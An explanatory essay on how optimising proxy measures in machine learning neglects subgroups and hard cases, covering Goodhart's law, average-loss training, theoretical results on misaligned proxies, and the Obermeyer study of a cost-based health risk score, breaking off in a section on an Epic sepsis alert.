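# How proxy objectives in machine learning lead systems to neglect difficult cases and subgroups

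## How optimising a stand-in measure leaves some cases behind

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data. Its builders choose a number that measures how well the system does, and a training procedure adjusts the system to improve that number. The number rarely measures exactly what people want. A hospital wants to find the patients who need care, and a school wants its pupils to learn, but datasets do not record need or learning directly. Builders therefore use something related that they can record, such as a bill or a test score. There would be very little machine learning without such substitutes, but a system can improve its score while serving some people, or some kinds of problem, badly.

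The *target* is what the people who build or use a system want it to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity they use in place of the target to train, select or judge the system. A *subgroup* is any set of cases that share a describable property, such as patients over seventy, photographs with snow in the background or questions in Swahili. A *hard case* is one the system is unlikely to get right with its present data and training. A system can do badly on a subgroup that is easy in itself only because the subgroup had little weight in training, and a hard case may belong to no group that anyone would think to name.

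*Proxy failure* is the point at which further gains on the proxy stop helping the target or begin to harm it. The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), in which John, Caldwell and colleagues use it more loosely for any divergence between a proxy and a goal, and stress that the divergence is often only partial. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rat tails and residents began to breed rats. The residents did this deliberately, but on their account proxy failure only requires a process that rewards or keeps whatever scores well, as a training procedure does. It does not require a large model either. Several of the public systems in which researchers have found neglected groups are simple regressions, which add up a few weighted variables.

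The general worry is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase, in which "target" means the proxy that people try to improve. (According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, the social scientist Campbell seems to have had the idea first.) *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also picks favourable noise, and the goal comes out lower than the score suggested. In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the old relationship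 between proxy and goal no longer holds, as with a wind gauge past its design limit. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between the two, for instance when a teacher simply changes the grades. In the adversarial variant, another party with different aims exploits the metric, like the people who supposedly bred cobras in colonial India to collect a reward for dead ones.

When the goal and the metric are each a single number for the whole system, neither shows who loses when they diverge. A proxy can be a good guide to a population but a poor guide to part of it. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) looked for this in online product tests, where companies use early signals such as clicks in place of slow outcomes such as retention. In thirty simulated tests on data from a short-video platform, the best early signals pointed the same way as the long-term outcome 97% of the time. Within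 segments of users, they pointed the opposite way from the overall long-term outcome in 68% of comparisons. On advertising data, the figures were 100% and 13%. This is weak evidence of harm, because it comes from a single-author preprint with simulated experiments, and because the study compared each segment's early signal with the long-term effect on all users, not on that segment. Where the two disagree, the early signal may be right and the users in that segment may really lose. The results do show that an early signal can agree almost perfectly with the long-term outcome overall, even when the signal within individual segments often points the other way.

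A system can neglect a group or a set of hard cases in at least four ways. The recorded outcome may be wrong by different amounts for different groups, an average may give small groups little weight, the score may count successes that would have happened without help, or hard cases may supply no training signal. These problems can occur together, but they need different remedies.

### Records that err unevenly

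Suppose two patients are equally ill, and a perfect scale of illness would score both at 10. The hospital has no such scale, so it trains a model to predict an outcome in its records instead. On that outcome, one patient scores 10 and the other 7, perhaps because the second lives far from a clinic and has seen fewer doctors. A model that predicts the records perfectly will rank the second patient as healthier. This is *label-choice bias*, the error that arises when the recorded outcome a model predicts departs from the target by different amounts in different groups.

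A stand-in measure distorts a ranking when its error differs between groups. If every patient's record were three points too low, the order would not change. More data and a better model do not correct the gap between groups, because they reproduce it more faithfully. The usual accuracy test does not reveal it either, because that test compares predictions with the same faulty records. Detecting the problem requires comparing the groups on a different measurement that is closer to the target.

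### Averages and small groups

The next route can occur even when the records are entirely correct. Most models come from *average-loss training*, also called empirical risk minimisation, which fits the model to minimise its mean error over all training examples. When the data contains several groups, this mean is the sum of the groups' mean errors, each multiplied by that group's share of the data. A group that makes up 5% of the data therefore contributes 5% of its mean error to the total, however large that error is.

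Take two models and two groups, one with 95% of the cases and one with 5%.

| | Accuracy on the 95% group | Accuracy on the 5% group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 60% | 96.1% |
| Model B | 95% | 90% | 94.75% |

Suppose model A is 98% accurate on a group that makes up 95% of cases and 60% accurate on the other 5%, while model B is 95% and 90% accurate on the same two groups. Average accuracy is 96.1% for A and 94.75% for B, so anyone who selects on average accuracy picks A. Compared with B, A is three percentage points more accurate on the large group and thirty points less accurate on the small one. In 10,000 cases, A makes 190 errors on the large group and 200 on the small group, so more than half of its errors fall on 5% of the cases. B would have the higher average only if the small group made up more than one eleventh of the cases, or about 9%.

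If the goal is to make as few errors in total as possible, A is the right choice, because it makes 390 errors and B makes 525. Average accuracy then measures the goal directly. It fails as a proxy when the people who use the system also want it to work tolerably for everyone, as they generally do in medicine or public services. In that case, *worst-group accuracy*, meaning accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, is more informative. It is 60% for A and 90% for B, but it can be computed only if the data include each case's group.

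The same arithmetic applies during training, before any selection. If two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, a change to the model lowers the average error whenever it cuts the large group's error by more than one nineteenth of what it adds to the small group's. This matters only when the groups compete, either because the model is too simple to treat them differently or because the small group has too few examples for the model to learn what is particular to it. If a single model can fit both groups well, minimising the average error serves both.

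Retraining can make this neglect worse. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers a service, such as a speech recogniser, that is repeatedly retrained on data from its users. Users for whom it works badly tend to leave, so their group shrinks in the next round of data. In the paper's model, each round's users from a group are those who stayed from the last round plus newcomers. If users leave at a rate equal to their group's error rate, and that rate stays constant, the group settles at the number of newcomers per round divided by the error rate. Suppose 950 newcomers join from the large group each round and 50 from the small one. Under model B above, the groups settle at 19,000 and 500 users, and the small group's share falls from 5% to 2.6%. Under model A, they settle at 47,500 and 125, a share of about 0.3%. The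 small group's errors would then count for even less in the average used to train the next model.

Training on average loss can neglect a group even when the groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that began with 1,000 users each and similarly high accuracy. Chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, training then shifted the model a little towards the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had nearly disappeared from the data. They illustrate the mechanism with one group at −1, another at +1, and a model that must choose a single number, with a loss equal to the squared distance. Choosing zero treats both groups alike, but under one natural assumption about how losses drive users away, that choice is unstable, and any disturbance sends the model towards the mean of one group or the other. As a remedy, they trained the model against the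 worst plausible reweighting of the data, so that high-loss examples count for more.

It is less clear how well this describes real services. The rule for when users leave is an assumption, and people often keep using a bad system because they have no alternative. The paper's evidence from human users comes from a text autocomplete task with paid online workers.

### Successes that needed no help

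A score may also count successes that a programme did not cause. Consider a tutoring scheme with 100 places, which its funders judge by the share of its pupils who pass an exam. Stronger applicants would pass 80% of the time without tutoring and 85% with it, while weaker applicants would pass 20% of the time without it and 40% with it. Filling the places with stronger applicants would produce 85 passes, five of them due to the tutoring, whereas taking weaker applicants would produce 40 passes, 20 of them due to the tutoring. Maximising the pass rate therefore means choosing the applicants who benefit less. *Cream-skimming* is the practice of raising a performance score by serving the cases most likely to succeed and leaving the rest, and it is familiar from employment services.

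The difference between a person's outcome with help and their outcome without it would show this, but no one can observe both outcomes for the same person. Estimating the difference requires a comparison group or an experiment, which is why so many scores leave it out.

Predictive models have a related problem, and understanding it requires two standard measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of actual positive cases that a model flags. If 100 patients in a ward develop an infection and an alert fires for 78 of them, its sensitivity is 78%. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity depends on the alert threshold the hospital sets, while AUROC summarises how well the model ranks cases without using any threshold.

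Both measures are averages over the positive cases, so good results on easy positives can make up for poor results on hard ones. Suppose 80% of infected patients are so plainly ill that staff have already noticed, and the model ranks such a patient above a random healthy patient 95% of the time. For the other 20%, whom nobody has noticed, it does so 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87, which looks respectable. Yet an alert is useful mainly for the patients nobody has noticed, and the AUROC counts every infected patient equally. This problem can arise even when the neglected cases do not form a small demographic group and the records contain no mistakes.

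### Hard cases without a training signal

Some systems learn by attempting each problem several times. An automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With sixteen attempts, at least one success is practically certain when p is one half, but the chance is only 1.6% when p is one in a thousand. In the other 98.4% of rounds, the system has no success on that problem to learn from. Training therefore improves performance on problems the system could already solve some of the time, which raises the average score, while performance on the hardest problems does not improve.

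This problem needs a different remedy from the trouble with averages. Giving a small group more weight helps that group, but reweighting does nothing for a problem that yields no signal, because any multiple of zero is zero. The difficulty also arises only when a model learns from its own successes. If each training example came with the correct answer, a hard case would produce a large error and therefore a large update. A model that receives only a verdict on its own attempts gets no such update from the problems it handles worst.

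### A model of what goes unmeasured

Research on fairness in machine learning has mostly developed separately from research on AI alignment, which asks how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats fairness and bias as "fundamentally alignment problems" because they also involve a system acting on a reward that differs from the welfare of the people concerned. If that is right, general results about incomplete rewards should apply to neglected groups. The best-known such result comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020.

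Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the state of the world as a list of features, each a number with a lower bound. True utility rises with every feature. The proxy includes only some of the features and rises with each of those. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if its cost, which also rises with every feature, stays within a limit. A system changes the state step by step to maximise the proxy. They prove that if this process converges, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lower bound.

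The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process has converged while some omitted feature is still above its lower bound. Lowering that feature slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. Using those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the process cannot have reached the maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, but they measure only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises these two, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two of the four they measure.

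The features can be the well-being of different people as well as things like revenue, as the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If x is the welfare of one group, y is the welfare of a second group, and the proxy measures only x, then by the theorem the second group ends up with as little as it can have. This happens even if nobody wishes that group ill, because any resource still going to it would raise the score if it went elsewhere.

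This result depends a good deal on its assumptions. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee remarked that the requirement of strict increase in every feature was "doing a lot of work", and that a casual reader might think more was happening than really was. For two groups, the requirement means that improving one group's welfare always uses resources that could have helped the other. This is true when the groups share a fixed number of nurses' hours, but not when a better microphone improves speech recognition for every accent at once. In cases like the microphone, the unmeasured group may well gain along with the measured one.

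### When maximising the proxy does harm

The theorem establishes what happens to the unmeasured features but leaves open whether the outcome is bad overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it "may not even be suboptimal". In an example from Neth, true utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state sets each feature to about 3.32, for a total utility of about 6.64. A system that maximises x alone sets y to 0 and x to about 4.25, for a total utility of about 4.25.

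Whether that is a loss depends on the starting state. True utility drops from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). In the second case, maximising the crude proxy is better than doing nothing because y cannot fall below zero.

If the features are two groups, however, the division between them matters as well as the total. The second group falls to zero from either starting point, even when the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Someone who thinks that unacceptable would have to say that true utility is not a simple sum, which is possible in the model because true utility can incorporate concerns about fairness.

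The order of the system's changes matters as well as the final result. Suppose it uses up the spare resources before taking anything from y. From (2, 2), it can raise x to 4 while y stays at 2, which brings true utility to 6. After that, each gain in x comes out of y, and true utility falls to 4.25. Stopping when true utility reached 6 would have helped the first group a great deal without harming the second.

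A group can also end up at zero when the proxy does measure it. Suppose the proxy includes both groups but weights them by size, as an average does, giving 0.95x + 0.05y. In this example, the maximum occurs where 2^x is nineteen times 2^y, so 2^x = 19, 2^y = 1 and y = 0, the same result for the second group as a weight of zero. With a weight of 10%, y would be 1, and with 50% it would be 3.32. The figures depend on the shape of the constraint, but they show how an average that formally includes everyone can come close to leaving some people out.

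Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger theorem: optimisation must drive true utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first, compactness, applies to utility and cost together, and roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either too costly or undesirable. The second is that some unmeasured feature has a low enough lower bound. In the example, if y could fall to −1, maximising x would reduce the total to about 3.29, so the start at (2, 2) would no longer be safe.

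Neth raises two objections to the theorem. First, it shows only that proxies would do harm if the lower bounds were low, and in the actual world they may not be. Second, the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a floor, although surely a proxy can fail even where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Both objections apply to a group whose welfare cannot fall below some minimum, for example because the law guarantees emergency care.

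Neth replaces compactness with conditions on how much the unmeasured features matter. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one unmeasured feature above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best state. It may still improve on the status quo, so Neth adds a stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, which requires that some unmeasured feature is currently above its lower bound and that every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than the status quo. Where this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. Actual Balance holds if the status quo is (3, 3), since no state with y at zero is worth more than 4.25, but fails if the status quo is (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

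Actual Balance is the more useful test for neglected groups because people can debate it without discussing the geometry of utility functions. They have to decide whether things would be worse than today if a group received the least it could, whatever the others gained. Most people would say yes for patients in a health service, but they might not for a handful of unusual users of a music recommender. Actual Balance also requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not precise values.

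These results concern the long run and do not show how quickly things go wrong. Other theoretical work suggests that the amount of optimisation is decisive. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that if an agent's capabilities are constrained enough, some proxy will improve on present performance, however little information about the true reward the designer can convey. A sufficiently capable agent with the same limited information does worse than it would with none. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), much depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the proxy's error. If they are more common in the goal, hard optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, though the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

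An obvious policy, which Neth discusses as "chill optimization", is to optimise the proxy while true utility improves, stop when it starts to fall, and look for a better proxy. This can be done without writing down the true utility function, but someone has to notice the fall, which Neth concedes is hard when the effects are delayed or the features that matter go unmeasured. Harm to a subgroup can be even harder to notice. A small subgroup may lose out while the overall figures keep rising, and if the data do not record who belongs to it, its outcomes cannot be tracked separately.

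## Health spending used as a measure of health need

A well-known case of label-choice bias comes from US hospitals. Many health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to give every patient a risk score and look for candidates among the high scorers. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined one widely used score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

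Outside researchers can usually study a commercial algorithm only by probing it. In this case, the researchers had its inputs, its predictions, the outcome it was trained to predict and the patients' later health records, so they could work out where the disparity came from.

### How the score worked

The data covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Each year the software scored patients using their insurance claims from the year before, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in its programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

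The *label*, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital ideally wanted to know who would benefit most from the programme, but that requires an estimate of each patient's health both with and without it. Health systems instead assume that patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and try to predict need. Spending was a sensible choice of label because sicker patients tend to cost more and one aim of the programme was to save money. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has", and that many datasets include it in a form that needs no cleaning. Predicting cost was also the industry's usual practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted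 cost.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

A score is *calibrated* across two groups for some outcome if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. This score was close to calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Because these differences were only 3% to 4%, checking the software against the outcome it predicted would have shown almost no racial bias.

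Such a score can still understate one group's need. Suppose a year of care costs $2,000 per chronic condition for patients who can easily get to a clinic, and $1,500 for patients who cannot and so miss some needed care. A model predicts next year's cost perfectly, and the programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is above $7,000.

| Patient | Access to care | Chronic conditions | Actual cost and score | Admitted |
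|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 4 | $8,000 | Yes |
| B | Poor | 4 | $6,000 | No |
| C | Good | 3 | $6,000 | No |

Patients A and B are equally ill, but only A gets a place. A qualifies with four conditions, while B, who has poor access to care, would need five. The score is still perfectly calibrated for cost, because everyone who scores $6,000 goes on to cost $6,000. The problem becomes visible only by comparing B with C, who has the same score and the same cost but one fewer condition.

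When one group receives less spending than another for the same illness, its members tend to be sicker than members of the other group with equal costs. A score can then be calibrated across the groups for cost or for need, but not both. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because last year's claims already reflect how much care a patient managed to get.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in the hospital's records. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients, or $1,144 less when the comparison also held the particular illnesses constant. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Without adjusting for illness, Black patients cost about 12% more per year than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540),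 but they also had 58% more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20).

The study does not establish why spending differed. The authors cite research on how transport, work and childcare make it harder for poorer patients to see a doctor even when insured, and research on discrimination and mistrust. In one trial in Oakland, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care they were offered. The cause of the spending gap hardly matters for the audit, since the gap distorts the score either way.

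### How large the gap was

At the 97th percentile of scores, where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Counting conditions can miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who seldom see a doctor. That would tend to make Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap could be larger. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, which depend less on whether a doctor records a diagnosis, although someone still has to order the test. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

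The study simulated a correction to measure the effect on access to the programme. It compared the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

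These two percentages, the study's most quoted result, describe who would be automatically identified for the programme, not who joined it. By definition, 3% of the yearly patient records lay above the threshold, but only 1.3% were of people enrolled, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. The simulation also used each patient's actual illnesses in the year concerned, which would not be available to any model in advance. The 46.5% is therefore better read as a measure of how far the score departed from illness than as a forecast of what a corrected score would achieve.

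Doctors had the final say over many enrolments and could in principle have corrected the score, but they seem to have done little to correct it. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores, at that band's actual enrolment rate, would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference may well be chance (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. These simulations could not account for every administrative rule that affected enrolment, but they give little reason to expect a human reviewer to correct for a bad label.

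### Predicting a different outcome

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method for each and excluded race from the inputs, but gave each model a different label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They tested each model on patients it had not been trained on. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

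| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The group's share of all active chronic conditions rose by about 40%, its share of total spending fell by about a quarter, and its share of avoidable costs hardly changed.

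The programme existed partly to save money, which is the best defence of the original label. If total spending were the true target, a model that predicted it accurately would have no label-choice bias. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management programmes reduce only some costs, mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. For a hospital that wants to prevent emergencies, avoidable cost is therefore a better label than total cost on financial grounds alone, and it also brings in more Black patients. Unequal access to care may still distort it, because it is also a measure of spending.

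The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the model's inputs and training process but replacing its label, future cost, with an index that combined predicted cost with predicted health. With this change, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, which is good evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. The result is not evidence that patients fared better, because in 2019 the manufacturer and the researchers were still planning to build the change into a later version of the product.

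### Auditing a label

The study also provides a procedure for checking other scores, which starts with deciding what the score is for. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), with Obermeyer as lead author, tells auditors to write down the ideal target before they work with the data. For a care management programme, this might be "patients whose chronic illnesses are likely to get worse", which total cost does not fully measure.

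Next, the auditor looks for a second measure that is closer to the target than the label is and does not share the label's main fault. In this case, the label depended on access to care. Days spent in hospital would have been a poor check because they also depend on access. Blood pressure is better, although patients who never come to the clinic have no reading.

The auditor then compares the groups at equal scores. If R is the score, H is health on the second measure, and E stands for an average, the test is whether

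E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

holds across the range of scores. Differences near the threshold matter most, since that is where they change who gets help. In the toy example, the auditor would compare patients B and C, who both score $6,000, and find that one has four conditions and the other three. If there is a gap like this, the remedy is to train on the better measure, or on a combination that includes it.

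The procedure requires only the scores and the patients' records. A Brookings Institution article recommends this kind of audit to regulators partly because developers would not have to reveal how their models work. By contrast, according to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), a conventional validity test would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and cleared the model. This is plausible because the score predicted cost well, as it was built to do.

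An audit of this kind cannot prove that a score is fair. If doctors underdiagnose the same patients on whom insurers underspend, the second measure may agree with the label because both understate those patients' need. The auditor also has to decide which groups to compare. The 2019 study compared Black and White patients, and a hospital that ran only that comparison could miss a similar gap for rural patients or people who speak little English.

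### Leaving predictors out

A hospital may have to train on spending because it has claims data for every patient but good health measurements for only a few. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that a model trained on such a proxy can predict the true target, here health need, more accurately when it is given less information.

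Suppose that in the toy example, half the patients with each number of conditions have good access and half have poor access. A model that receives only the number of conditions will predict the average cost, $1,750 per condition. Patients A and B now both score $7,000 and C scores $5,250, so the scores follow illness exactly. The model is worse at predicting cost, with predictions $1,000 too low for A and $1,000 too high for B. Adding information about access would remove those errors but put B back below A.

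The general result concerns a true outcome Y, a proxy Y′, a set of predictors X that the builders will keep, and one more predictor Z that they might drop. Let P be the best prediction of the proxy from both X and Z, that is, E[Y′ | X, Z]. Without Z, the best prediction is E[Y′ | X]. Measured by mean squared error against the *true* outcome, the model with Z is worse by

E[Var(P | X)] − 2 E[Cov(P, Y | X)].

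Adding Z gives different predictions to people who have the same X. The first term is the error this extra spread adds, and the second is the error it removes by following the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the covariance is zero or negative, dropping Z never increases the error and generally reduces it. The same algebra shows that dropping Z also helps when the covariance is positive but, on average, less than half the variance. In the toy example, patients with equal numbers of conditions are equally ill by assumption, so the covariance is zero and information about access only adds error. But if the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, more information does help, as is usually advised.

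In many cases the theorem reduces to the rule that a model should leave out a predictor if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes with more of the proxy but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. The main example is arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrests will therefore raise its estimate of that person's future offending when it should lower it. This holds only if the neighbourhood itself has little influence on crime. In a simulation of offending by 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county, the model without location did better under some assumptions about that influence and worse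 under others.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on health data. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish patients' records, so they had released a synthetic dataset that imitates the statistical patterns in them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on this dataset to predict future cost. One used 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model would have enrolled more Black patients and more high-need patients, meaning those with at least three chronic diseases in the following year, even though it was still trained to predict cost instead of health need.

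This result is encouraging, but it comes from one test on synthetic data, and because the test removed 22 predictors at once, it does not show which of them caused the harm. The method is also difficult to apply, because the rule about signs requires builders to know how a predictor relates to the true outcome, and they lack data on that relationship. The paper suggests measuring the true outcome for a small sample, too small to train a model but large enough to compare models, or checking whether the conclusion holds under a range of assumptions.

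Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that removing race from risk calculators would harm patients of all races, because doctors who know more about a patient can choose treatment better. His argument assumes that the calculators accurately predict the disease itself. He also quotes the Chicago Booth guide's advice to focus on the outcome a model predicts, on the grounds that a model with a biased proxy stays biased whatever its inputs. The kitchen-sink result shows that, although the bias may remain, the choice of inputs can make it larger or smaller.

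*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood et al., 2023) uses a sounder label. It estimates diabetes risk from a national survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests, so the data depend less on whether a person regularly sees a doctor. A model without race or ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients. At a screening threshold of 1.5% risk, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening that was likely to benefit them. Whether a model should use race, past spending or a postcode therefore depends on how well its label measures the target. Leaving out a useful predictor usually reduces accuracy when the label measures the target well, but when the label is a distorted proxy, the same predictor may mainly help the model reproduce the distortion.

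### When a correct label still misses the target

Some mismatches remain even if every label is correct. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) points out that medical records describe what happened to patients under the care they received. Doctors choosing a treatment, however, usually want to know what would happen to different patients if they all received the same care.

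Tal's example is a project from the 1990s that used machine learning to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was death, and there was no reason to doubt that deaths were counted correctly. One of the models learned that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatic patients did die less often in the data, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the model would have given them lower priority and withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive.

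The same objection applies to chronic conditions as a replacement for cost. A patient whose diabetes is stable because a nurse calls her every week will have few flare-ups, and a model trained on flare-ups may rate her as not needing the nurse. The sickest patients are also not always the ones a programme can help most. Someone with five severe but untreatable conditions may gain less from it than someone with two that are treatable but poorly controlled. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal problem, which health systems turn into a prediction problem by assumption. They also checked whether the programme had a large effect on their health measures and ruled one out, which makes the measures more trustworthy for the audit but does not show who would have benefited. Predicting benefit directly, as the UK does when it allocates livers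 for transplant, requires stronger assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

Tal's objection means that a score can pass an audit against a second measure of illness and still direct help to the wrong people. The case for better labels still holds, because patient B in the toy example is worse off under a cost label whatever one thinks about counterfactuals.

### The US rule on decision tools

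The 2019 study is still a standard example in the research literature. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the study's findings rest on one algorithm at one academic medical centre. This caution is fair for the exact figures and the doctors' behaviour, but it applies less to the central finding, because the manufacturer found the same kind of gap in national data.

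US law has also changed since the study. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a new rule under it that includes a section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations covered by the rule must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI or other such tools in care. They had until 1 May 2025 to comply with these duties. Around that time the American College of Radiology reported that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and undergone a major reorganisation, leaving its enforcement plans unclear.

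In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the provisions of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity (*Tennessee v. Kennedy*). An HHS notice of 2 June in the Federal Register (2026) lists the annulled provisions, and § 92.210, the section on decision tools, is not among them. The notice confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force, so the duty still stood as of June 2026, though this is not evidence that HHS enforces it.

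In December 2025 the HHS office responsible for health information technology separately proposed to certify health software without requiring "model cards", which describe how an AI tool works. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, an overview by a law firm, gave August 2026 as the expected date for the final version and noted that health systems would lose this transparency. Without model cards, a hospital might find it harder to discover that a score predicts spending. It could still compare the health of patients from different groups who have the same score, using only the scores and its own patients' records.

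## A sepsis alert that did best on patients already being treated

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and prompt antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances. Its early signs are vague, so doctors recognise some cases late. More than half of US hospitals use electronic records software made by Epic Systems. Epic built a model into this software to warn staff about inpatients at high risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It was meant to help staff treat patients earlier when nobody had yet recognised their sepsis. But the usual performance score gave the model equal credit for flagging patients whom doctors were already treating.

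### How doctors' suspicions enter the score

The original model, released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression. It converts a weighted sum of items from the patient's record into a risk score, and the penalty keeps the weights small to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Epic trained it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest test of the model's timing. At their hospital, the University of Michigan's, the model scored every inpatient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The hospital set the alert to fire at a score of six or more, within Epic's recommended range of five to eight.

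The model's inputs include antibiotics. Doctors usually order antibiotics, or a blood culture to look for microbes, because they already suspect an infection. These orders therefore predict sepsis very well, and training that rewards only accuracy will give them weight. Researchers call this *label leakage* because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

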